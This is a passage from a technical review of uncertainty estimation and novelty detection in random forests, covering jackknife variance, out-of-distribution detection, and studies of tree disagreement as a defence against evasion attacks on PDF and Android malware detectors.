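Hofman, Hüllermeier and colleagues later proved that this kind of test favours total uncertainty, because the best order in which to reject inputs is by expected loss, which total uncertainty estimates. They call judging aleatoric and epistemic measures by such curves "somewhat questionable". Their proof also shows that, if the aim is to reduce the number of wrong answers, the total uncertainty measure to use is one minus the largest averaged probability, the simple confidence score that many reject options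 already use. An experiment with a forest on Covertype, a dataset of woodland types, agreed with the theory.

### Would a new training set change the prediction?

The variance across the trees' predictions differs from the statistical uncertainty of the forest's prediction. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) uses the variance as a rough guide to uncertainty but warns against confusing the two. If 60% of trees vote "repay", the variance across trees is 0.24, but a forest trained on a fresh sample of applicants might still produce almost the same 60%.

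Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, showed how to estimate this stability without collecting new data or training new forests. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the examples, so for any example *i* there are many trees that never used it. The jackknife compares their average prediction, *p̄*₍₋ᵢ₎, with the average over all trees:

$$\hat V_J = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar p_{(-i)} - \bar p\right)^2$$

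If leaving out any single applicant hardly changes the prediction, the estimated variance is small. A related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, considers a slight reduction in each example's weight instead of its removal. It uses the covariance between *N_i*, the number of times example *i* appears in a tree's sample, and *t*, that tree's prediction:

$$\hat V_{IJ} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}(N_i, t)^2$$

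With too few trees, random noise in these covariances makes the variance estimate far too large. Wager and colleagues correct for this by subtracting *n*/*M* times the variance across trees. For 1,000 examples, 1,000 trees and an evenly split vote, the correction is 0.25, or a standard error of 0.5 on a probability. With 100,000 trees, it falls to 0.0025, or a standard error of 0.05. The ordinary jackknife needs 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) later gave theoretical support for using the infinitesimal jackknife on a large class of forests.

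Wager and colleagues applied the method to a spam filter with 57 features. They trained three forests on 3,065 emails, allowing each split to consider 5, 19 or all 57 features. The forests were almost equally accurate, at 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7%, but the one that considered every feature had much larger standard errors, so more data might change many of its predictions. With 5 features per split, nearly all standard errors were below 0.1. If this forest gives an email a spam probability of 0.5 ± 0.1, it would probably still be unable to classify that email with more data.

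The jackknife therefore measures one form of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from which training data happened to be sampled. It doesn't measure how far individual outcomes vary around the prediction. *Random forest as a generic framework for predictive modeling* makes this distinction for forests that predict numbers. The jackknife gives a standard error for the expected value, while other methods estimate the range in which a new observation is likely to fall.

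An unusual input can have a high variance. In a forest that predicted cars' fuel consumption, the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a truck, had one of the larger standard errors, although its prediction was almost exactly right. But an input far outside the data can have a variance of zero. All 100 trees vote "repay" for the mistyped income, whichever examples they used, so every covariance is zero. The jackknife estimates only how much the prediction would vary with a new sample of applicants from the same population, and here it would stay the same.

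### MACAU

Merilinna (2023), in *Advanced Uncertainty Quantification and Novelty Detection for Random Forest Models*, tried to overcome this limit by changing what the leaves contain. The method, called MACAU, starts from an ordinary trained forest and fits a small linear model in every leaf. Each model uses only the training examples in its leaf and the features tested on the path to it. For an input *x*, the model in tree *i* returns a prediction μ_*i*(*x*) and a variance σ²_*i*(*x*). The law of total variance then combines the trees:

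$$\text{total}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mu_i(x)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If some linear leaf models rise more steeply than others, the gap between their predictions widens as an input moves away from the data, which can't happen with the constants in an ordinary forest's leaves. A basic version of MACAU keeps the constant leaves. For classification, the full version replaces the linear models with logistic regressions, which predict probabilities.

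Merilinna doubted that linear models alone would be enough and added three novelty scores. "Novelty" measures how far an input lies from the training examples in its leaf, adjusted for the variance and covariance of the features and averaged over the trees. "Conditional novelty" does the same but uses only the features tested on the path to the leaf. "Inference novelty" measures how unusual the predicted value is for that leaf.

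The tests covered regression only. The first used a wavy curve with a single feature and treated inputs from outside the training range as out-of-distribution. The second used an artificial dataset with ten features, five of which affected the outcome, and the third used California house prices, with eight features. For the second and third tests, Merilinna split the data in half by the value of one feature, trained on one half and used the other as out-of-distribution inputs. He then swapped the halves, and did the same for every feature. The table shows the AUC for telling out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones, averaged over the features in the second and third tests.

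| Score | One feature | Ten features | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest: variance across trees | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MACAU, constant leaves: epistemic | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MACAU, linear leaves: epistemic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| MACAU: conditional novelty | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MACAU: novelty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On the curve, the ordinary forest's variance was lower for the out-of-distribution input than for the in-distribution input in about four pairs out of five. Merilinna found this surprising, since epistemic uncertainty should reflect a lack of knowledge. Linear leaves fixed the problem on the curve, but the improvement almost disappeared on the datasets with several features.

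The novelty score did much better, but the task was easy. Because the forest was trained on one half of a feature's range, nearly every out-of-distribution value fell outside the training range, and a simple range check on each feature would also catch almost all of them. Conditional novelty scored lower partly because it ignores features that the trees do not use. That is not always a fault, since an odd value in a feature irrelevant to the outcome may do no harm.

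### Is uncertainty about the label a sign of unfamiliarity?

The weak results for epistemic uncertainty may arise because the measure doesn't suit the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label to assign, while out-of-distribution detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, a photograph from the training distribution may have an uncertain label because it contains several objects.

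Li and colleagues tested 14 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set thresholds on scores based on the networks' confidence so that 95% of ordinary images were accepted. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images.

They extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty. A model becomes more certain of its parameters as the training data grow, and with unlimited data its epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as unfamiliarity. In an experiment with a network that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

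This last step doesn't fully apply to forests, because their trees can keep disagreeing no matter how much data they have. Suppose the bank's records contain only high earners with long-held jobs, who all repaid, and low earners with new jobs, who all defaulted. Either feature separates the classes perfectly, so each tree needs only one split. If each split considers one feature chosen at random, about half the trees use income and half use time in the job. For a high earner who started work last week, the votes divide evenly and the epistemic uncertainty is close to 1. More records of the same kind would not change this, because the disagreement comes from the random choice of features.

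The central argument still holds. If an applicant's income and time in the job are both far above anything in the records, every tree votes "repay" and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. Both applicants are unfamiliar, but only the one whose features point to different labels gets an uncertain prediction.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) trained forests of 1,000 trees on one population and tested them on equal numbers of cases from that population and a different one. The table gives the AUC for telling the two populations apart with Shaker and Hüllermeier's epistemic uncertainty and with the researchers' own method, Risk Advisor. Risk Advisor trains ten boosted models to predict a classifier's errors and uses their epistemic uncertainty.

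| Training population | Unfamiliar population | Forest's epistemic uncertainty | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wines | Red wines | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Heart patients in the US | Heart patients in the UK, Hungary and Switzerland | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Men in census records | Women in census records | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| White law students | Black law students | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The forest's epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than chance in all four tests, but it worked well only for wine and was barely better than guessing for heart patients. This fits Li and colleagues' argument. Red wines may differ from white ones in ways that make the trees disagree about quality, while patients from another country may differ in ways that don't affect the trees' votes.

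### Does success at out-of-distribution detection validate a measure?

Even so, when researchers test uncertainty measures on out-of-distribution detection, they mostly do it to judge epistemic uncertainty, according to *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for measuring and testing uncertainty. The reasoning is that a model has learned least about inputs unlike any it was trained on, so a good measure should give those inputs the highest values.

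Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, dispute this. Standard epistemic measures, including the mutual information in the entropy decomposition, estimate what they call regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction is than the best possible prediction for the same input. The best possible score for out-of-distribution detection is a different quantity:

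$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Here *p*_out and *p*_in are the densities of out-of-distribution and ordinary inputs at *x*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score has a higher detection rate than this ratio at any given false-alarm rate. The ratio doesn't involve the labels or the model's errors, so it can be high when there is no regret, as with farmers who repay exactly as the forest predicts, and low when regret is high, as with an ordinary applicant whom the forest has misjudged.

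Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which most datasets lack. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them using images that many people had labelled independently, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 pictures. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected out-of-distribution images, then correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not. Repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave a correlation of 0.93, so chance in training does not explain the mismatch. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces with estimated ages, at 0.64 and 0.47.

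All 14 methods used neural networks, so these correlations may not hold for forests. The argument about the density ratio still applies because it doesn't depend on the model. Lahoti and colleagues' results for forests also show that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Lahoti and colleagues measured how well a forest's overall uncertainty identified its own mistakes, which is closer to measuring regret than detecting unfamiliar inputs is. For heart patients, the AUC for identifying mistakes was 0.75, although epistemic uncertainty had scored only 0.55 at finding patients from other countries. For wine, the scores were 0.65 for mistakes and 0.84 for unfamiliar wines.

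## Does disagreement among the trees expose attacks?

If trees disagree more about attacks than about ordinary inputs, a forest's votes can be used to detect attacks. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) tested this idea on malicious PDF documents and Android apps. Its method, mutual agreement analysis, needs neither a second model nor examples of attacks. The method flagged most of the altered documents that would otherwise have passed as harmless, but it largely failed when the malicious content was in places the forest's features did not cover.

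### The agreement score

For a forest with two classes, let *v* be the vote share of either class. The agreement is

$$A = 2\,|v - 0.5|$$

Agreement is the majority's share of the votes minus the minority's, so a unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. If *v* is 0.9, the agreement is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and if *v* is 0.6, it is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The forest returns its usual prediction when the agreement reaches a threshold, and otherwise labels the input "uncertain". Smutz and Stavrou mostly used a threshold of 0.5, so a document was uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious". With that threshold, the forest would return its prediction when *v* is 0.9 but label the document uncertain when *v* is 0.6.

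Devos and colleagues later used a score called ambiguity, 1 − |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the forest's predicted probability of the positive class. When *p* is the vote share, ambiguity equals 1 − *A*, because |2*p* − 1| = 2|*p* − 0.5|. The two example votes have ambiguities of 0.2 and 0.8. The two scores rank inputs in opposite orders, so evidence about one also applies to the other. This relation can be slightly inexact in a forest that averages leaf probabilities instead of counting votes.

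In malware detection, attackers want the forest to answer "benign". An operator who treats uncertain inputs as suspicious flags everything with more than 25% of votes for "malicious", whereas a majority rule flags only inputs above 50%. For catching attacks, this is equivalent to lowering the vote threshold. However, a separate "uncertain" label lets the operator send those inputs for slower analysis instead of blocking them.

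### The cost on ordinary documents

PDFrate, the detector in the main experiment, is a forest of 1,000 trees. Its 202 features describe a document's structure and metadata, such as the number of fonts and scripts. Smutz and Stavrou used two versions. The Contagio forest was trained on a public set of 10,000 documents, and the University forest on more than 100,000 documents whose identity the researchers kept private.

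They collected 110,000 documents from the web and email traffic of a real network, set 10,000 aside and scored the rest. They took the correct labels from antivirus scans run several months later.

| Forest and documents | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio, 99,727 harmless | 98,076 | 1,611 | 40 |
| University, 99,727 harmless | 99,217 | 455 | 55 |
| Contagio, 273 malicious | 0 | 19 | 254 |
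| University, 273 malicious | 0 | 0 | 273 |

The University forest labelled 0.456% of the harmless documents as uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives 0.2%, which doesn't match its own counts. A majority vote would have produced 150 false alarms, and the uncertain label reduced these to 55. All 455 uncertain documents were harmless, so an analyst reviewing them would have found no attacks. The forest already classified every malicious document in this traffic as malicious by a large majority, so the test measures how much review work the method adds but not how well it catches evasion.

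The results were worse on more varied malware. *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015), an earlier report on the method, gives results for 6,000 malicious and 6,000 benign documents from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files. The documents came from the year after the University forest was trained. That forest labelled 3.68% of the documents uncertain but passed 95 of the malicious ones (1.58%) as benign. The older Contagio forest labelled 18.9% uncertain and passed 841 (14.0%). Smutz and Stavrou suspected that few of these files were designed to evade PDFrate, so a large majority of trees can vote for the wrong class even without an adaptive attacker.

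The 2015 report also proposes using the share of uncertain inputs to estimate a forest's error rate when the true labels are unknown. For the Contagio forest, the estimate of 18.9% was close to the majority vote's error rate of 18.1%. For the University forest, the estimate was nearly double the actual rate of 1.9%. The estimate can also be far too low, because it leaves out every error on which the trees agree.

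### Documents altered to look harmless

The first set of attacks came from *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. They had studied an earlier defence for PDFrate that anticipated a particular attack, and found that its accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. Their own attacks added decoy content to malicious documents to make their features look more like those of harmless ones.

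Smutz and Stavrou recreated these attacks with 100 documents per scenario. Before the changes, the Contagio forest had confidently labelled all of them malicious. The attacker always knew which kinds of features PDFrate used, but in some scenarios didn't know its training set or type of classifier and used substitutes. The table shows how the Contagio forest labelled the altered documents.

| What the attacker knew besides the features | Benign under a majority vote | Benign despite the uncertain label | Uncertain | Malicious |
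|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Training set | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Both | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

When the attacker had full knowledge, 33% of the attacks passed as benign. When the attacker didn't know the training set or the type of classifier, 10% or fewer did. The University forest gave a similar result on the full-knowledge documents, which the attacker had built with the Contagio training set. A majority vote would have passed 84 of them as benign, but only 7 passed when the forest could label documents "uncertain". Smutz and Stavrou therefore recommend keeping the training set private and adapting it to each network.

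These figures don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The attacks predate the defence and were designed to produce a low "malicious" score, without considering the 25% limit. An attacker who knew the limit could keep making changes until the score fell below it, if the available changes could lower the score that far.

### A document inside a document

Maiorca and colleagues had developed a second set of attacks, which instead started with a harmless document and hid malicious content inside it while changing the visible structure as little as possible. The table shows the labels for 100 documents of each kind.

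| Hidden content | Contagio: benign / uncertain / malicious | University: benign / uncertain / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Executable program | 77 / 23 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 80 |
| Script | 30 / 70 / 0 | 0 / 77 / 23 |
| Complete PDF document | 93 / 7 / 0 | 81 / 19 / 0 |

The stronger University forest classified none of the first two kinds as benign. The 2015 report notes that Smutz and Stavrou had retrained this forest after the attackers submitted such files to the PDFrate website, which may have helped. But the forest still classified 81 of the 100 documents with a complete malicious PDF inside them as benign, and the other 19 as uncertain.

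The malicious PDF lay in a compressed part of the outer document, which PDFrate did not decompress. The features described little more than the harmless outer document, so most trees classified it as harmless. In the Contagio forest, only about 3% of the trees voted "malicious" on average. The attackers had hidden the same PDF in all 100 documents. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted that PDF and scored it alone, 97.6% of the Contagio trees and every University tree voted "malicious".

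No score based on the votes can correct this kind of failure, because two documents with the same feature values reach the same leaves and get the same votes, whatever else they contain. The remedy is to change what the forest measures. Smutz and Stavrou point out that operational systems usually run PDFrate inside software that unpacks embedded files first. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF malware detectors, describes another system that analyses embedded PDFs separately. It catches all attacks of this kind but misses more than 30% of those that hide a script or an executable program.

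### Malware families missing from the training data

Smutz and Stavrou also tested the method on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin originally used a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature it finds in an app. They replaced this model with a forest of 1,000 trees and reduced more than 500,000 possible features to 891 durable ones, plus counts for each category of feature. Under a majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.06%, slightly worse than the linear model, which detected nearly 94% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

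They then withheld one of 20 malware families at a time from the training data. On average, the forest labelled 75.2% of the apps in the missing family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, so it flagged 83.4% in all. The original linear model detected 50.6%.

The comparison is biased in the forest's favour, however, because the forest raised more false alarms. With the agreement threshold at 0.5, it flagged about 4.9% of harmless apps, nearly five times the linear model's rate. The linear model would also have caught more of the missing families with a lower threshold. Smutz and Stavrou don't report the linear model's detection rate at 4.9% false alarms, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from disagreement among the trees.

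Three families also differed from the average. The forest recognised most of family P as malicious without having trained on it, because P closely resembled other families. It misclassified most of families Q and R as benign. Drebin's features were good enough to identify Q when its apps were in the training data, but too weak to identify R reliably even when R's apps were included.

### Choosing the threshold

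Raising the agreement threshold makes more inputs uncertain. For a threshold *t*, an input is uncertain if its vote share is between (1 − *t*)/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. The table shows the effect on the University forest, using the harmless network documents and the 100 altered documents built with the Contagio training set.

| Threshold | Uncertain range | Harmless documents labelled uncertain | Altered documents passed as benign |
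|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 84 |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | 0.147% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 35–65% | 0.256% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 0.456% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5–95% | 3.01% | 0 |
| 1 | 0–100% | 46.4% | 0 |

More than half of the altered documents scored between 40% and 50%, just on the benign side of the boundary, so even a narrow uncertain range caught many of them. At a threshold of 1, the forest classifies a document only when all 1,000 trees agree, which leaves nearly half the harmless documents uncertain.

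A threshold of 0.8 stops every attack here and makes only 1.27% of harmless documents uncertain, but an operator would have to choose the threshold without seeing the next attack. The share of documents marked uncertain also depends on the mix of documents. On the VirusTotal collection, half of which was malicious, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased that share from 3.68% to 22.6%.

### Does distance from the training data explain the disagreement?

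Smutz and Stavrou attribute split votes to extrapolation. The trees should agree on the right answer for inputs close to the training data, because they were trained on similar examples. Each tree extrapolates differently for inputs further away, so disagreement should grow with distance.

As evidence, Smutz and Stavrou compared the first 25 trees of the Contagio forest across nine attack scenarios. Almost every tree did better than the forest's average on some attacks and worse on others, and none was consistently strong or weak. This shows that the trees make different mistakes, but not that the mistakes increase with distance from the training data, because they did not measure that distance for any document.

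The explanation fails in at least two ways. First, distance does not always produce disagreement, as the unanimous vote on the mistyped income shows. Family Q may be a real example, since Smutz and Stavrou say that its apps differ too much from other malware for the forest to flag them. If difference alone caused disagreement, the trees should have split on these apps. The apps may have resembled harmless ones, but the study did not check this.

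Second, closeness to training examples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The 100 documents with a hidden executable program kept nearly all the structure of harmless ones. The Contagio forest confidently labelled 77 of them benign, while the University forest confidently labelled 80 of them malicious. An attack can therefore get a large majority of trees to vote for the wrong class by resembling that class's training examples. The 2015 report acknowledges that measuring agreement is of limited help to a weak classifier.

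A different explanation fits the altered documents at least as well. The decoy content changed some features to values typical of harmless documents and left others as they were, which put the altered documents partway between malicious and harmless ones. Trees that relied mainly on the changed features would vote "benign", while the rest would still vote "malicious". On this account, the votes split because the disguise is incomplete, and a more complete disguise would reduce the disagreement. That would explain why more documents passed when the attacker knew the training set and the type of classifier, and so could imitate harmless documents more accurately. The experiments did not record distance or which features each tree used, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

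### Sampling features or sampling data

Smutz and Stavrou used support vector machines, classifiers that each draw a single boundary between two classes, to test whether sampling features or sampling examples matters more for detecting attacks. One of the attacks in Šrndić and Laskov's study follows the slope of such a model's output to find a harmless-looking version of a malicious document. It worked very well against a single support vector machine, which gave the altered documents an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious.

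The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 support vector machines and counted their votes as they would for a forest. When they trained each model on all the features but only a random part of the data, the ensemble flagged none of the attacks, whatever the sample size. When they trained each model on all the data but only a random subset of the features, the results depended heavily on the size of the subset. The table shows how many of 100 documents the ensemble handled correctly, counting an attack as correct if the ensemble labelled it malicious or uncertain.

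| Share of features per model | Attacks, training set unknown | Attacks, training set known | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 7.5% | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| 10% | 99 | 92 | 93 |
| 12.5% | 5 | 1 | 94 |

Only subsets of 10% worked well. With smaller subsets, the ensemble flagged most harmless documents, and with slightly larger ones it missed nearly all the attacks. The range that works is so narrow that an operator would need examples of attacks to find it.

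Sampling features can help because some models may then use none of the features an attacker alters. If documents have 20 features and an attacker gives 5 of them harmless values, a model that uses 2 features chosen at random has a (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%, chance of using none of the altered ones. More than half the models therefore vote as they did before the attack, and the ensemble is at worst uncertain. If each model uses 10 features, the chance falls to 1.6%, so the attack can influence nearly every vote. Sampling the data offers no such protection, because every model still uses all the altered features.

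The result supports the idea that an incomplete disguise splits the vote, but it applies only partly to random forests. A forest draws a new subset of features at every split, so a deep tree may use many features in total. Trees also change more than support vector machines do when their training data change, so sampling the data may add more diversity to a forest. Smutz and Stavrou did not vary either kind of sampling in PDFrate, and they left the effects of tree depth and the number of features per split to future work.

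The attacker had also built the documents to evade a single support vector machine rather than the ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou argue that an ensemble has no single predictable boundary to attack, but they did not test an attack designed for it. The 2018 survey describes this experiment as a direct attack on the ensemble that "completely evaded" the system. In fact, the best ensemble flagged more than 90 of the 100 documents in both scenarios.

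### Retraining on uncertain inputs

Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose the most useful new examples for training. Smutz and Stavrou used the Contagio forest to score the 10,000 network documents they had set aside, and selected the 200 with more than 25% of votes for "malicious". A majority vote would have misclassified 57 of these. They added all 200 to the training set with their correct labels and compared the new forest with others trained on larger sets of randomly chosen additions. The table shows the results for the 99,727 harmless documents.

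| Documents added | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98,076 | 1,611 | 40 |
| 2,500 at random | 99,332 | 363 | 32 |
| 7,500 at random | 99,502 | 218 | 7 |
| 200 selected | 99,506 | 209 | 12 |
| All 10,000 | 99,540 | 182 | 5 |

The 200 selected documents did nearly as well as all 10,000, and an analyst would need to label only 2% as many. The selected documents were not compared with 200 chosen at random, but even 2,500 random ones helped less.

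However, retraining also pushed 14 of the 273 malicious documents just below half the votes for "malicious", both with the selected documents and with every random addition. All 273 had been above half before. A majority vote would now miss these 14, but they remained uncertain, so an operator who reviews uncertain documents would still catch them. The new examples came from the same network as the test documents and did not include the altered ones, so the experiment shows improvement on ordinary traffic but does not show resistance to evasion.

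The method also depends on correct labels. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) warn in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* that attackers can corrupt a system that retrains itself on new inputs without true labels. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that attackers could partly predict which inputs an operator would add, but do not see how attackers could exploit this.

### Later attacks and attempts to repeat the tests

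Smutz and Stavrou's evidence dates from 2016 or earlier, and independent tests of PDFrate with the uncertain label are hard to find. The 2018 survey reports a comparison of several detectors on 1,500 documents with hidden malicious content, but this version of PDFrate was unavailable and was left out, so the survey's favourable assessment of it is based on the original figures. Devos and colleagues later used ambiguity as a baseline for detecting attacks on forests, which is closer to a replication, but they used different attacks and datasets.

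Other researchers have attacked PDFrate without testing the uncertain label. Xu and colleagues gave an automated search access to the share of trees voting malicious in a replica of PDFrate. For each of 500 malicious documents, the search found a version that still behaved maliciously but that the forest classified as benign. This took an average of 16 minutes per document on an ordinary desktop computer. But any share below 50% counted as a success. In one example, the share fell from 99.8% to 43%, which mutual agreement analysis would label uncertain. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't show how many of these documents would have been labelled benign rather than uncertain. Smutz and Stavrou included charts for this attack in their conference slides, but their paper gives no results for it.

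Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding the exact vote share, since attackers can use it to see whether each change helps. Xu and colleagues agree that this would hinder such a search, but other results suggest that it offers limited protection. For 388 of the 500 documents, versions built to evade a different detector, without access to PDFrate, also evaded PDFrate. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a later attack that needs only accept-or-reject answers, tested on a replica of PDFrate. This test, too, used the ordinary 50% cutoff.

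Smutz and Stavrou also considered it impractical to optimise an attack directly against a forest, because its decision boundary is too complex. Kantchelian and colleagues published an exact search that does this in the same year, but the inputs it finds usually have low agreement among the trees. A proper test of mutual agreement analysis would have to search for inputs that a large majority of trees assign to the wrong class, using only changes that an attacker can make.

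## How can a forest recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Some novelty scores use the classifier's own trees to measure how much an input differs from the training data. Others require a separate forest or an estimate of how dense the training data are near the input.

scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes two tasks. In outlier detection, the training data already contain the unusual examples and the aim is to find them. In novelty detection, the training data are clean and the aim is to judge a new input. A reject option needs novelty detection, but researchers designed several of the methods below for outlier detection, and some of these work less well on inputs that were absent from training.

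Suppose a bank has records of 200 applicants. The 100 who defaulted earned £20,000 to £40,000 and had spent up to 5 years in their current job. The 100 who repaid earned £60,000 to £80,000 and had spent 10 to 15 years in theirs. Both features are spread evenly within each group. Either feature separates the groups, so about half of the classifier's trees split on income and half on time in the job.

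Applicant C earns 70 but started the job 2 years ago. Each figure is common in the records, but nobody there has both. Applicant D earns 70 and has been in the job for 12 years, but a clerk entered the income as 70,000.

### Sharing leaves with the training data

The proximity of two inputs is the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Applicant C shares a leaf with the high earners in the trees that split on income, and with the low earners in the trees that split on time in the job. C therefore has a proximity of 0.5 to everyone in the records, while two people from the same group have a proximity of 1.

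Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler turned proximity into an outlier measure. Kuchar (2026), in *RFX-Fuse*, a software package that restores several of their methods, gives the formula for an example *n* in a class *j* with *N_j* members:

$$\text{raw}_n = \frac{N_j}{\sum_{m \in j,\, m \ne n} \text{prox}(n,m)^2}, \qquad \text{outlier}_n = \frac{\text{raw}_n - \text{median}_j}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

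The median is taken over the raw scores in the class, and the MAD (median absolute deviation) is their typical distance from that median. In a large class, an example with a proximity of 0.5 to every other member has a raw score of about 4, and one with a proximity of 0.1 has a raw score of about 100. If the median is 4 and the MAD is 2, the second example's outlier score is 48. Outlier scores above 10 usually indicate an outlier, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

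A new input has no known class, so *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) calculates a separate outlier score for each class. Applicant C has a raw score of 4 for both classes, while the people in those classes have raw scores of about 1.

The votes would also reveal C, because they split evenly. Proximity adds information when the trees agree on a class but place the input in leaves with different people. Suppose salaried employees and pensioners both repay but reach separate leaves. An applicant who lands with the employees in half the trees and with the pensioners in the other half gets a unanimous vote for "repay", but has a proximity of at most 0.5 to anyone. In Kuchar's test on credit records, the forest gave the most unusual borrower only a 5% probability of default, so a check on confidence alone would probably have accepted the prediction.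 However, the data don't show whether this borrower was a real anomaly.

The original definition of proximity exaggerates the separation between classes when trees grow until their leaves are pure, as Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) point out in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*. Two training examples of different classes can then never share a leaf in a tree trained on both. The definition can also make an ordinary new input look unusual, because the input sometimes lands in a leaf of the wrong class, which a training example never does in a tree trained on it.

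Their alternative, RF-GAP, compares each training example with others using only the trees trained without it. Each of these trees divides one unit of proximity among its own training examples in the leaf that the left-out example reaches. Rhodes and colleagues proved that these proximities reproduce the forest's predictions exactly, so an input's proximities to the training examples of a class add up to the forest's probability for that class.

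This property has a drawback for novelty detection. An input's proximities add up to 1 however far it lies from the data, and its average proximity to a class is only the predicted probability of that class divided by the class's size. Squaring the proximities, as Breiman and Cutler's measure does, adds some information about how evenly they are spread. Rhodes and colleagues judged the outlier scores by eye, noting, for example, that some of the highest-scoring handwritten digits are hard even for people to read. They left measuring detection performance to future work.

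### Vote distributions and proximity kernels

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues proposed two novelty detectors for forests in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*. RFV uses the distribution of votes over the classes, and RFP uses the proximity matrix as a kernel, a measure of similarity that can replace ordinary distance in other algorithms. The vote distribution adds information beyond the vote share only when there are more than two classes. For example, a forest that gives each of ten classes about 10% of its votes has not matched the input to any class.

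Zhou and colleagues tested both detectors on one artificial and five benchmark datasets. They reported better accuracy and recall than two common alternatives, support vector domain description and a Gaussian mixture model. The first draws a boundary around the training data, and the second describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped densities.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018) later built a forest with a fuzzy zone around each split, where a tree can label an input an outlier before it reaches a leaf. On four datasets, this forest had better overall recall, precision and accuracy than RFV and RFP, and did about as well as a one-class support vector machine. That machine is closely related to support vector domain description, so the advantage that Zhou and colleagues found may not hold on other data.

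Neither detector would flag applicant D, because D reaches the same leaves as the high earners and so gets the same votes and a proximity of 1 to each of them.

### Isolation forests and local outlier factor

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It doesn't use class labels. Each tree takes a small random sample of the training data and splits it at a random value of a random feature, then repeats this on each part until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after few splits. The score is

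$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the length of the path that *x* takes through one tree, *E*[*h*(*x*)] is its average over the trees, and *n* is the number of examples in each tree's sample. The constant *c*(*n*) is the average path length expected for a random tree with *n* examples, which is about 10.25 for the usual sample of 256. An input whose mean path length equals *c*(*n*) scores exactly 0.5. With samples of 256, a mean path length of 5 gives a score of 2^(−5/10.25), or 0.71, and a mean path length of 12 gives 0.44.

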